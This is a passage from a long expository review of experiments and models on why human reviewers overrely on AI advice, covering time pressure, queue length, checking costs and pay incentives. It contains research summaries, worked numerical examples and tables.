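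If reviewers get used to hurrying, unused time is a less reliable sign that they trust the AI too much. A hospital might give its doctors longer to review each AI draft and find that they check no more than before. The managers could wrongly conclude that the doctors had never been short of time, when the doctors had got into the habit of reviewing quickly because they used to have too little time.

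### The same people keep accepting faulty advice

Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants of the second experiment into two equal groups by how much faulty advice they accepted in the first ten minutes. People's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both with timers (χ² = 16.1, 136 people) and without (χ² = 19.6, 130 people). These values mean that about two in three people stayed in the same group, compared with one in two by chance.

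Time limits cannot explain why some people accept more faulty advice than others under the same limit. These people must differ in some other way that lasts at least 20 minutes. They may differ in how often they think the AI is wrong, but they may also differ in their skill with logic puzzles, their dislike of effort or their interest in the $3 bonus for the best performer. Swaroop and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely. The paper also reports that overreliers answered faster, but this result is unreliable because the correlations, −0.04 and −0.02, are much too small to be significant in groups of this size.

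Stable differences between people are also compatible with a large effect of time pressure. Suppose one person accepts 30% of faulty advice without timers and another accepts 50%. If timers add 18 percentage points for both, they accept 48% and 68%. The second person still overrelies more, but the timers cause more than a third of the first person's errors.

A person's habits may also change with time pressure. In the first experiment, people's overreliance in their first shift predicted their overreliance in the other three shifts only if the first shift was timed. The result for untimed first shifts comes from only 41 people, who would have seen about two faulty recommendations each in five minutes, so the measure may have been too crude.

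Overreliance also rose in one case where the time limit and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. When advice came with the question and there were no timers, people in the mixed group followed faulty advice more often than people in the AI-before group (p = 0.001). Earlier researchers had found this "scarcity effect", in which people rely more on advice they receive less often. With timers, the difference disappeared.

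If some people are prone to overreliance, a remedy could target them. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard questions when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way but were faster when the advice came first.

### Hotel reviews, with a deadline or a fine

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a deadline with a financial penalty. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The verdict appeared alone, with influential words in the review highlighted, or with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

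Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the baseline scheme, a correct answer earned $0.50. Under payment pressure, a wrong answer also cost $0.80. Under time pressure, a correct answer earned $0.50 only if it came within 30 seconds.

To measure appropriate reliance, Haduong and Smith tracked how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. With the written explanations, time pressure significantly lowered both measures.

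When hurried, the participants with written explanations changed more of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected fewer of their wrong answers. They had become worse at telling good advice from bad. If hurry simply made people defer to the AI, we would expect them to correct more wrong answers, not fewer. For example, a participant who switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements when she has time and 50% when she is hurried will spoil more of her right answers but also correct more of her wrong ones. Some participants did also describe plain deference, including one who said that in the timed cases she had just gone along with the AI's decision.

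Participants in the timed condition also had time left, taking an average of 20 of the 30 seconds allowed. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse results to rushing.

Under payment pressure, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. The formula for checking time predicts this, since a missed error now cost more. But their accuracy hardly changed, probably because looking longer revealed nothing new. In earlier tests, people had identified fake reviews only 55% of the time, and nothing on the screen could prove that a review was genuine. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews, which is no better than chance. Reviewers in this position need better evidence more than they need time or a warning.

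The trust results are also hard to explain if reviewers miss errors simply because they trust the AI too much. Participants were asked about their trust in the AI advisor after the task, and those who reported more trust had been better at resisting its wrong advice and had taken less of its right advice.

### Does hurry protect the first answer?

A time limit can apply before or after people see the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), in which people always answered alone before they saw the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. The effects also depended on the task.

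One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and hurried people may stop sooner. When the advice comes with the question, the first answer is the AI's, so hurry should increase overreliance, as it did among the alien doctors. When people answer before seeing the advice, they are anchored to their own answer and should keep it if they have less time to reconsider. If so, time pressure could make a person rely on the AI more or less depending on when the advice appears, even if their trust in it stays the same.

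This account fits the hotel-review experiment less well. Those participants also answered before seeing the AI's answer, so hurrying should have helped them keep their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Instead, they gave up more of their correct answers when they were shown written explanations.

### Short and long working sessions

Two experiments from 2026 gave people much longer, but neither planted errors in the AI's output, so they don't measure how much wrong output people accepted. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. In the interactions that the researchers classified, the one-hour group used the AI's output almost unchanged more often than the four-hour group (25.6% against 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%). These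 figures measure how much the developers relied on AI, but not whether they relied on it too much, since reusing code that works is sensible.

In the other experiment, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay about whether a town should accept a polluter's offer (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*). Some had a chatbot from the start, some only near the end and some not at all. Having the chatbot from the start improved the essays of people with 10 minutes, but among those with 30 minutes, people who started without it tended to write better essays.

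The extra 20 minutes barely helped people who had the chatbot from the start, although nobody could finish early. They also remembered less of the documents than people who never had the chatbot. Like the medical students who left the drug reference closed, they had time to read the sources but apparently did not use it that way. But the chatbot never misrepresented a document in the researchers' own tests, so participants who relied on its summaries may have judged its accuracy correctly.

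### What the speed of an answer can show

A person who accepts wrong advice may have stopped looking too soon, or she may have treated the advice as strong evidence. Her answer is the same in both cases, but her response time can differ. Psychologists use evidence-accumulation models to infer what happened during the decision from answers and response times.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, describe a model in which the possible answers race against each other. Each answer gathers evidence at its own rate, and the first to reach a threshold wins. The time an answer needs is

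(threshold − head start) / rate

plus a constant for seeing the display and pressing the key. The head start varies randomly from one decision to the next. Hurry lowers the threshold, so that people answer on less evidence.

Advice can affect the race in two ways. It can directly raise the rate at which evidence builds up for the recommended answer, which researchers call excitation, or lower the rate for the opposing answer, which they call inhibition. If excitation is strong enough, the recommended answer can win before the person has taken in anything from the task itself. This cannot happen with inhibition alone, because the evidence for the recommended answer still has to come from the task.

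In an invented example, suppose that evidence for the right answer starts at 0 and grows by 5 units per second, while evidence for the wrong answer starts at 3 and grows by 3 units per second. The threshold is 10 units, or 6 when the person is in a hurry.

| | Right answer would take | Wrong answer would take | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no hurry | 2.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds | Right |
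| No advice, hurry | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second | Wrong |
| Wrong advice raises the wrong answer's rate to 4.5 | 2.0 seconds | 1.6 seconds | Wrong |
| Wrong advice lowers the right answer's rate to 4 | 2.5 seconds | 2.3 seconds | Wrong |

Reviewers may accept wrong advice because they are hurried, because the advice feeds directly into their answer, or because it slows the opposing answer. All three produce the same error, so researchers can't distinguish them from a single decision, but they can by comparing response times across hundreds. Hurry makes every answer faster, with or without advice. Direct feeding speeds up only the answers that agree with the advice. If the advice slows the opposing answer, people who resist wrong advice will take longer than they would have without it.

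In this model, error rates alone are also not enough to measure how much people rely on advice. Suppose that in the same example both head starts vary at random between 0 and 4, and that wrong advice always raises the wrong answer's rate to 4.5. The advice then raises errors from 0% to 31% without hurry, and from 13% to 40% with hurry. The increase is 31 percentage points without hurry and 27 with it, although the person relies on the advice equally in both cases. An experimenter with only these error rates might conclude that hurried people rely on advice slightly less.

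### Advice that slows an answer and advice that feeds one

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied this model to a simulated air traffic control task. Their 24 participants decided whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with advice that was right 90% of the time. Fitting the model takes this many decisions per person because it uses the whole spread of response times, not just the average.

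Right advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Correct answers took 2.48 seconds on average when the advice was wrong, compared with 2.02 seconds for matched cases without advice. Right advice hardly changed the speed. This pattern is expected if advice slows the opposing answer, and the fitted model supported this explanation. Advice had a much weaker direct effect on the answer it recommended, and simulations suggested that this effect caused little of the harm from wrong advice.

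Participants therefore made more errors because of the advice, even though they still looked at the aircraft. People who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79). As with the pathologists, using advice in the same way could help in most cases and do harm in the rest.

The instructions and feedback may have made participants unusually careful. Strickland and colleagues warned them that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was much larger than the penalty for rejecting correct advice, and told them about each error as they made it. The researchers found no significant link between trust and the use of advice, but 24 participants are too few to rule one out.

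A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Participants mainly treated the less reliable aid as an advisor. With the more reliable aid, they also counted the recommendation directly as evidence for an answer. Participants who did this to a greater extent reported more trust in the aid.

This correlation connects trust with a particular step in the decision, which error counts could not do, but it does not show over-trust. Participants in the earlier experiment were right 89% of the time without help, so it would make sense for people like them to rely on an aid that is right 95% of the time. The correlation also does not show whether trust led people to use the advice this way or using it this way led them to report more trust.

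The threshold can reflect trust as well as lack of time. A reviewer who thinks the AI almost never errs may lower her threshold because she sees no need for more evidence, even when she has plenty of time. In the 24-person experiment, advice had little effect on thresholds, so this effect was small there, but it could be large with a more trusted system.

In both experiments, judging the aircraft was the participants' only task. In the 24-person experiment, they had up to eight seconds per decision and usually took about two. The researchers did not vary the limit, so the results leave open whether a tighter deadline only lowers the threshold or also makes people give the advice more weight.

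In one later experiment, Boag, Strickland and colleagues added another task, asking participants to press a different key whenever an aircraft had a particular call sign. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed the results in the 2026 guide and found that advice fed directly into answers less when people had this extra task. Participants also raised their thresholds. We would expect the opposite if busy people simply deferred to the machine, although the evidence that advice fed directly into answers was weak even without the extra task.

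The extra task gave participants a reason to slow down, because anyone who answered at once on the AI's advice would have missed the call sign. A doctor with forty drafts waiting also has more than one thing to attend to, but she is under pressure to hurry, so she might lower her threshold rather than raise it as these participants did.

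## Customers waiting: queue length and following the algorithm

People often work faster when more customers are waiting, although a very heavy load may tire them and slow them down again. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) reviews this research and notes that most of it measures speed rather than quality. Busy workers also pass more requests to colleagues when they can. With an algorithm, they can pass work to it instead, and they may do so because they trust it or because it saves time.

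Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this choice in a laboratory experiment with simulated customers. They varied how fast customers arrived and how good the algorithm's advice was, and some participants worked without an algorithm. According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, roughly 400 people took part.

### Recommending jokes to a growing line

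Participants recommended jokes to customers. An online appendix, *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, contains the instructions for participants whose customers arrived quickly and who had the better algorithm. For each customer, they saw how that customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then chose one of eight other jokes to recommend. The algorithm compared the same four ratings with a database of other people's tastes.

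Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes each. Customers arrived at random, one every 8 seconds on average, and appeared as yellow circles in a line on the left of the screen, with the number waiting shown underneath. Pay for each customer depended on how much they liked the joke and how long they had been there, including time in the line. In the instructions' example, a customer who gets a joke after 23.5 seconds and rates it 6.5 earns the participant 16 cents. Customers still waiting at the end of a round earned the participant nothing.

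Under these rules, a slow decision delayed everyone further back in the queue. For example, a participant who spends 12 seconds on each customer serves about 25 in a round, while about 37 arrive. The 25th customer arrives after about 200 seconds and gets a joke after about 300, and the last dozen never get one.

Participants saw the algorithm's choice by clicking a button that also selected that joke. They could still change the selection, but accepting it took only one more click.

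The experiment had no planted errors. Customers liked some jokes more than others, and participants had no source to check the advice against, such as the medical students' drug reference. Following the algorithm more often is therefore not in itself overreliance, and when the algorithm was good, following it was usually the better decision.

### Following advice without working faster

Participants were more willing to follow the advice when customers arrived quickly or when the algorithm was better. Snyder and colleagues found that people with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people with no algorithm, while people with the worse algorithm made slightly worse ones. This last result is the closest the experiment comes to showing harm from bad advice, and the effect may have been small because people followed the worse algorithm less often.

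However, having an algorithm helped participants serve customers faster only when customers arrived quickly and the algorithm was the better one. Participants in that group were especially fast in later rounds, when they increasingly accepted the algorithm's choice by default. In the other groups, participants with an algorithm were no faster than those without one, even though they sometimes took its advice.

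Following an algorithm's advice can save time or take extra time. Someone who studies the four ratings and picks a joke before looking at the algorithm's choice does slightly more work than someone without an algorithm, while someone who presses the button at once skips that work. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, written by the editors of the journal issue in which the study appeared, describes a range from deliberate consultation to automatic defaulting. Counting accepted recommendations does not distinguish between the two ends of this range, but measuring the time spent on each customer can.

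Neither a good algorithm nor a long line was enough on its own to make people faster with the algorithm than without it. Lack of time alone should also have produced quick acceptance among busy people with the worse algorithm, and trust alone should have produced it among people with the better algorithm and slow arrivals. Snyder similarly said in the University of Michigan article that workers take advice quickly only once they trust the algorithm, and only if the workload is right.

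Participants in every group would have earned more by spending less time on each decision, and they worked slowly even though they could see the line and knew that waiting customers were worth less. They may have wanted to do the task well for its own sake, or they may not have noticed how much one slow decision reduced their earnings from later customers.

### Busy workers learn more about the algorithm

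In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier working paper, Snyder and colleagues found that a heavier load made people rely more on the algorithm and that this effect grew over time. They attribute the growth to busy participants having more chances to use the algorithm and see how well it did. Fast arrivals therefore affected both how much time participants had and how much they knew about the algorithm.

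Learning alone could produce the same pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose people start accepting the algorithm's choice by default once they have served a certain number of customers and seen that it works. This number differs between people, with every value from 1 to 125 equally common. Busy participants serve 25 customers in each round, and the others serve 15.

| | Busy participants who accept by default | Other participants who accept by default |
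|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20% | 12% |
| After round 3 | 60% | 36% |
| After round 5 | 100% | 60% |

The gap between the groups grows from 8 percentage points to 40, even though nobody in the example accepts advice in order to save time. The gap disappears when we compare participants who have served the same number of customers. Busy participants reach 75 customers after round 3, and the others reach 75 after round 5. After 75 customers, 60% of each group accept advice by default.

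Experimenters could prevent this confound by ending the session after a fixed number of customers instead of minutes. Both groups would then have equal experience, although the group with slow arrivals would work longer and might get more tired or bored. Experimenters could also teach everyone about the algorithm beforehand, for example with 50 practice cases that show how its choices turned out, and then hide the results during the main task.

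Participants would still learn something about the algorithm if the results were hidden. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* credits the joke experiment with the idea of "learning by using", in which workers judge an algorithm through repeated use without explicit feedback on its performance. For example, a participant might notice that the algorithm usually picks the joke she had in mind. The number of cases would therefore have to be equal even in an experiment without feedback.

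Changing the arrival speed halfway through would test the two explanations more directly. Participants who follow the algorithm to save time should follow it less once the line is short, whereas those who have learned that it is good should keep following it. Some might also keep following it out of habit, which may be why the alien doctors kept working fast after their timers were removed. Asking participants before and after the change how often they expect the algorithm to beat their own choice would help separate habit from belief.

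In the working paper, Snyder and colleagues also found that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, even though relying on it improved their performance. They relied on it more after the researchers taught them about it, especially with abstract descriptions of its benefits. Low trust was therefore probably one reason they relied on it so little, and a longer line and a better explanation could both increase their reliance.

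In the joke task, people saw the payoff from the last customer straight away, so more experience should have made their beliefs more accurate. A doctor who approves AI drafts rarely gets such prompt feedback. If she misses a wrong dose, she may hear about it weeks later or never, while every draft that causes no complaint looks like a success. She could come to trust the AI too much just by approving many of its drafts, and this would happen sooner if she were busy.

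People may also learn little about a machine however long they use it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a theoretical paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in which people making high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses, can remain permanently unsure whether the machine is better than they are. If busy operators stop tracking an automatic system's performance, as in the conjecture mentioned earlier, their opinion of it would also become outdated. A heavy load can therefore increase trust, distort it or keep it from changing, depending on what people find out after each case.

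### How waiting time grows

A reviewer whose opinion of the AI never changes still has a reason to check less when the queue gets longer. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this reason from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their model, tasks arrive at random times, an AI drafts each one, and a human team checks each draft for r minutes. Each further minute of checking finds fewer errors, as in the checking model described earlier, and some errors remain however long the team looks. For the rest, κ is again the average time it takes to find an error. (Bartolucci and Vivo use the symbol for the inverse of this time, as a measure of the reviewer's skill.)

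Errors that get through come back later as rework, such as corrections or complaints, and the same team has to deal with them. A draft therefore takes r minutes of human time if all goes well, and r + R minutes if an error gets through and needs R minutes of rework. If τ (tau) is the average of this total, the average wait before the team starts on a task is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × τ

ρ (rho) is utilisation, the share of the team's capacity that the work takes up. For a single reviewer, it is the arrival rate multiplied by τ. c² measures how much the time per task varies, and equals the variance divided by the square of the average. It is large when most drafts need only a quick check and a few come back needing hours of rework.

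Because of this variation, AI can reduce the average time per task and still lengthen the average wait. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a task done by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, each task takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks return with rework that averages about 2 hours 20 minutes. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a nearly overloaded team gains more from the lower average than it loses from the variation.

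The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) makes waits grow very fast as utilisation approaches 1. The table uses invented figures for a single reviewer whose drafts take 10 minutes each on average, including rework, with c² = 1. In the last column, each draft takes an extra half minute to check and the rework is unchanged.

| Drafts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average wait with half a minute more checking |
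|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes | 172 minutes |

Between the first row and the last, the reviewer's work almost doubles, but the wait becomes nine times as long. An extra half minute of checking makes little difference when the reviewer is busy half the time, but at 90% utilisation it nearly doubles the wait.

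The formula holds only when utilisation is below 1. Above that, work arrives faster than the team can do it and the queue grows without limit. A participant in the joke experiment who took 12 seconds per customer would have had a utilisation of 1.5, and the line would have kept growing until the round ended.

### Why an unbiased reviewer lets more drafts through

An extra minute spent checking one draft delays every draft already in the queue and every draft that arrives before the queue next empties. In the example above, the total delay across these drafts averages ρ/(1 − ρ)² minutes, which is 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, 20 minutes at 80% and 90 minutes at 90%.

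Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the reviewer first glances at a draft for warning signs, such as vague citations or a missing calculation, and estimates the chance π that it contains an error. If a minute of checking costs θ (theta) and an error that gets through costs K, a check is worthwhile only when

π > θκ/K

and the earlier formula for the best checking time becomes κ ln[πK/(θκ)]. The next table applies this rule to the same reviewer. It assumes that she needs 2 minutes on average to find an error and that a missed error is as bad as 800 minutes of somebody's waiting.

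| Utilisation | Price of a minute, in minutes of waiting | Drafts worth checking | Time spent on a draft with a 10% risk | Errors missed in such drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Risk above 0.5% | 6.0 minutes | 5% |
| 80% | 20 | Risk above 5% | 1.4 minutes | 50% |
| 90% | 90 | Risk above 22.5% | None | 100% |

The reviewer estimates the risk correctly in every row, so she trusts the AI no more at 90% utilisation than at 50%. She sends out more wrong drafts because the people in the queue would lose more from her checking than they would gain. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result from assumptions about costs. They did not observe any reviewers, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative rather than estimated from a workplace.

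The table treats utilisation as fixed, but shorter checks also shorten the queue, so each further minute of checking causes less delay. Checking time and utilisation therefore have to be calculated together. Bartolucci and Vivo did this for two workflows that receive the same number of drafts, one with more risky-looking drafts. The riskier drafts needed more human time, which lengthened the queue and increased the delay caused by each minute of checking. As a result, the level of risk at which a check was worthwhile rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would be checked in the safer workflow but not in the riskier one. Busy periods often bring harder cases too, so reviewers may check least during the periods when drafts most need checking.

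Their formula for the price also multiplies the extra waiting by the arrival rate. This mixes a cost per hour with a cost per draft, so the exact thresholds depend on the unit of time. The tables above leave that factor out. With or without it, a busier queue raises the price of checking.

### When skipped checks come back as work

A reviewer who skips checks to shorten the queue may lengthen it. Suppose 12 drafts arrive per hour, 10% of them are wrong, and each missed error causes an hour of rework. Without checking, each hour's drafts create 72 minutes of rework, and the queue grows without limit. If the reviewer needs 2 minutes on average to find an error and checks each draft for 2.2 minutes, she misses a third of the errors. Checking and rework then take about 50 minutes of every hour, so she can keep up.

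Bartolucci and Vivo include rework when they calculate queue length, but their checking rule holds the loss from a missed error constant as the queue grows, which overstates how far checking should fall. Rework and checking use the same scarce minutes, so the value of the time they take rises at the same rate. If rework by the same team were the only loss from an error, the two increases would cancel out, and the reviewer should check every draft with a risk above κ/R, which is 2/60 or 3.3% in this example, whether the queue is long or short.

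A long queue therefore justifies less checking only if some of the harm from missed errors falls outside the queue. If a doctor misses an allergy, the patient's reaction is no worse on a busy day than on a quiet one, but the doctor's time is worth more on the busy day. In the model, the queue can then be a good reason to check less, provided that the values it uses for harm and time are right. If another department corrects the errors, the reviewer's own queue may look manageable because she has moved part of the work elsewhere. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend tracking each task after it leaves the reviewer and recording whether it returns, since the time spent on the first check does not show this.

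The rule also assumes that errors do not depend on where reviewers look. In fraud detection or security review, someone who learns which cases are not checked can make an attack look just safe enough to go unchecked. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest checking some cases at random in such settings, although their model does not include this.

A threshold for checking could explain why participants in the joke experiment became faster with the algorithm only when arrivals were fast and its advice was good. Checking might be worth the time with the worse algorithm even when the line is long, and with slow arrivals even when the algorithm is good. But participants did not work as fast as the pay rules rewarded, which a reviewer who followed the model exactly would have done. They seem to have responded to the line in the direction the model predicts, but less strongly.

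## When correcting the AI costs effort or earns money

A reviewer with plenty of time and an accurate opinion of the AI may still let errors through if catching them brings her only extra work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh what they would gain from doing or checking a task against the effort it takes, and accept the AI's answer when the effort is not worth it. How much people overrely on AI would therefore depend on the circumstances.

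In one study, participants had to say which of four exits from a maze was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, where a wrong route visibly crossed a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggested exit. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference. People accepted more wrong exits when the AI described the route in words ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, than when it drew the route.

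In another of their experiments, 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). This figure appears to be in log-odds, judging from the paper's other estimates. If so, low pay multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 2.5, and someone who accepted 30% of wrong exits at 50 cents would accept about 52% at 1 cent. Leaving out the drawn route made the check harder and, on the same scale, multiplied the odds by about 12, a larger effect than the fiftyfold difference in pay.

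Participants received a basic fee of $4 for about 20 minutes. The AI had been wrong in one practice maze out of five, so a participant whose checks never missed an error would earn an average of 10 cents per check at the higher rate, equal to 30 seconds of basic pay. At the lower rate, the average would be a fifth of a cent, equal to about half a second of basic pay.

Trust is unlikely to explain the effect of pay, because each person worked with the same AI at both rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues also gave no feedback after the practice rounds and never stated the AI's accuracy, so people had little reason to change how much they trusted it. But the experiment didn't compare the two rates without the AI, and people may choose more carelessly when paid less. Someone choosing at random among four exits would pick the AI's wrong one a quarter of the time, even without relying on the AI.

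### Typing in the right number

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied effort in a task closer to office work. This is the annotation experiment with 2,784 people mentioned at the start. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure the AI had supposedly extracted, such as the emissions of one type in 2020, and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect.

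The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves and had the correct values from expert annotators. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. A wrong suggestion might come from another year or another type of emissions, contain a mistyped digit, or break one of the rules shown on the screen.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, had to type the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. The others only had to mark it. Beck and colleagues also randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would win a £0.75 bonus. Everyone received £1.95 for the task.

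Participants who had to type in a value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others (p = 0.028), but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Beck and colleagues graph the changes in missed errors and false alarms without stating the figures. But because accuracy rose by 2 points, the typing requirement must have prevented two more false alarms than genuine corrections in every 100 judgements. If it prevented three genuine corrections, for example, it prevented about five false alarms.

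Beck and colleagues favour the explanation that participants missed errors because they were avoiding work. But a participant who suspects an error may instead accept the AI's suggestion because she cannot work out the right value to type. Having to enter a correction could also have made people more careful, since someone who looks for the right value may find that the AI was correct. That would explain the drop in false alarms.

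Knowledge mattered in this task. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was worth 7.5 pence, less than a minute's basic pay, to a participant with an average chance of winning.

### Attitudes and effort in one experiment

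A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, each on a seven-point scale. People with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. The typing requirement, by contrast, replaced one kind of mistake with another and did not lower accuracy.

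That ranking does not mean that trust matters more than effort, because the two effects, which the paper again gives as plotted coefficients, measure different things. The analysis of attitudes compares quarters of the sample, ranked by enthusiasm for AI, while the analysis of effort compares typing one number with typing none. Effort might well have mattered more if each correction had required a paragraph of justification, and attitudes would have mattered less if the participants had all held similar views.

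The two findings also support different conclusions about cause. The researchers randomly assigned who had to type in a value, so the requirement must have caused the difference in corrections, apart from random variation. Because they did not assign attitudes toward AI, sceptics may also differ in other ways, such as being more careful or better at reading tables, which would help them catch errors whatever they thought of AI. Participants took the survey before the task, so doing badly on the task cannot have shaped their answers, and the link between attitudes and errors remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But concluding that attitudes caused the errors requires assuming that no other difference between the groups did.

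Researchers could have attributed the missed errors to trust if they had only the survey, or to effort if they had only the typing requirement. But both findings come from the same people reviewing the same errors, so those who favor one explanation can't dismiss the evidence for the other as a quirk of a different task.

Beck and colleagues tried to vary trust by randomly assigning participants to see either three right or three wrong suggestions first. Those who began with wrong suggestions handled the later ones no better than the others. If trust in this AI caused the missed errors, a bad start should have made people more careful. However, some may not have noticed that the first suggestions were wrong, and the researchers did not ask whether people's opinions of the AI had changed. The later suggestions were also wrong more often than right, which could have quickly evened out the two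 groups' opinions.

### Paying people to work alone

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turned the cost-benefit account into a formula. A person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task herself. A right answer earns γ (gamma), a wrong one costs β (beta), and solving takes effort worth λ (lambda). If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, accepting pays at least as well as solving when

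P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving the problem is as bad as losing 1 penny. A person who would be right 75% of the time expects to gain 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 pence from solving it herself. If the AI is right 60% of the time, she expects to gain 0.60 × 6 = 3.6 pence from accepting its answer. She therefore does better on average by accepting, even if she knows that the AI is right less often than she would be.

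A bonus for solving can correct this, but it can also overcorrect. Suppose any right answer earns 3 pence, plus another 3 if she found it herself. Solving still brings her 3.5 pence, and accepting the same AI brings only 1.8, so she does the work. But accepting an AI that is right 90% of the time would bring only 2.7 pence, so she would also do the work when the AI is more accurate than she is.

Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 people, 60 in each. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images and saw the AI's answer and its confidence for each. If they chose to classify an image themselves, the AI's answer disappeared and they picked one of 16 categories. The researchers chose ten of the images because people usually got them right and the AI got them wrong.

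| | Flat rate | Bonus for any image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving it alone | None | 3p | 6p on half of the images |
| Accepted the AI's answer, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, images where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
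| Accuracy, images where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, even though everyone used the same AI and had five minutes. The figures for all images overstate the drop because the researchers gave the most weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted. Averaging the results for the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33%.

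The evidence that the bonuses improved accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report very small p-values even for differences of one percentage point, but groups of 60 people are too small to support them. A recalculation from their effect sizes gives a 95% range of about −3 to +5 points for the targeted bonus's effect on accuracy, and −3 to +18 points on the images where people do better. The drop in acceptance on those images, from 22.1% to 13.1%, is more certain, with a range of about 2 to 16 points.

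Accepting the AI's answer also accounted for less than half of the errors on those images. At the flat rate, participants got about 50% of them wrong, 22% by accepting the AI's answer and 28% by choosing wrongly themselves. With the bonus for any image, they accepted fewer wrong answers but chose wrongly themselves more often, on about 36% of the images. Counting only accepted suggestions would have shown a great improvement and missed this increase. Some of these wrong choices were probably still the AI's answers, since participants admitted pressing "solve" and entering what the AI had suggested, just to collect the bonus.

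Effort spent on one image also left less time for others. The group with the targeted bonus was the most accurate but finished the fewest images, so it gave about 15 right answers in the five minutes, compared with 16 for the group paid a flat rate.

### Higher stakes and more deference to wrong advice

If people check more when a right answer pays more, they should also check more when a mistake has worse consequences. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected high stakes to discourage overreliance, but noted that they could not test this with their mazes. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested it with 40 pictures of imaginary creatures made of blocks. Participants diagnosed a bone disease from visible symptoms, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong about 12 of the pictures. They saw the same pictures both times, but in a different order.

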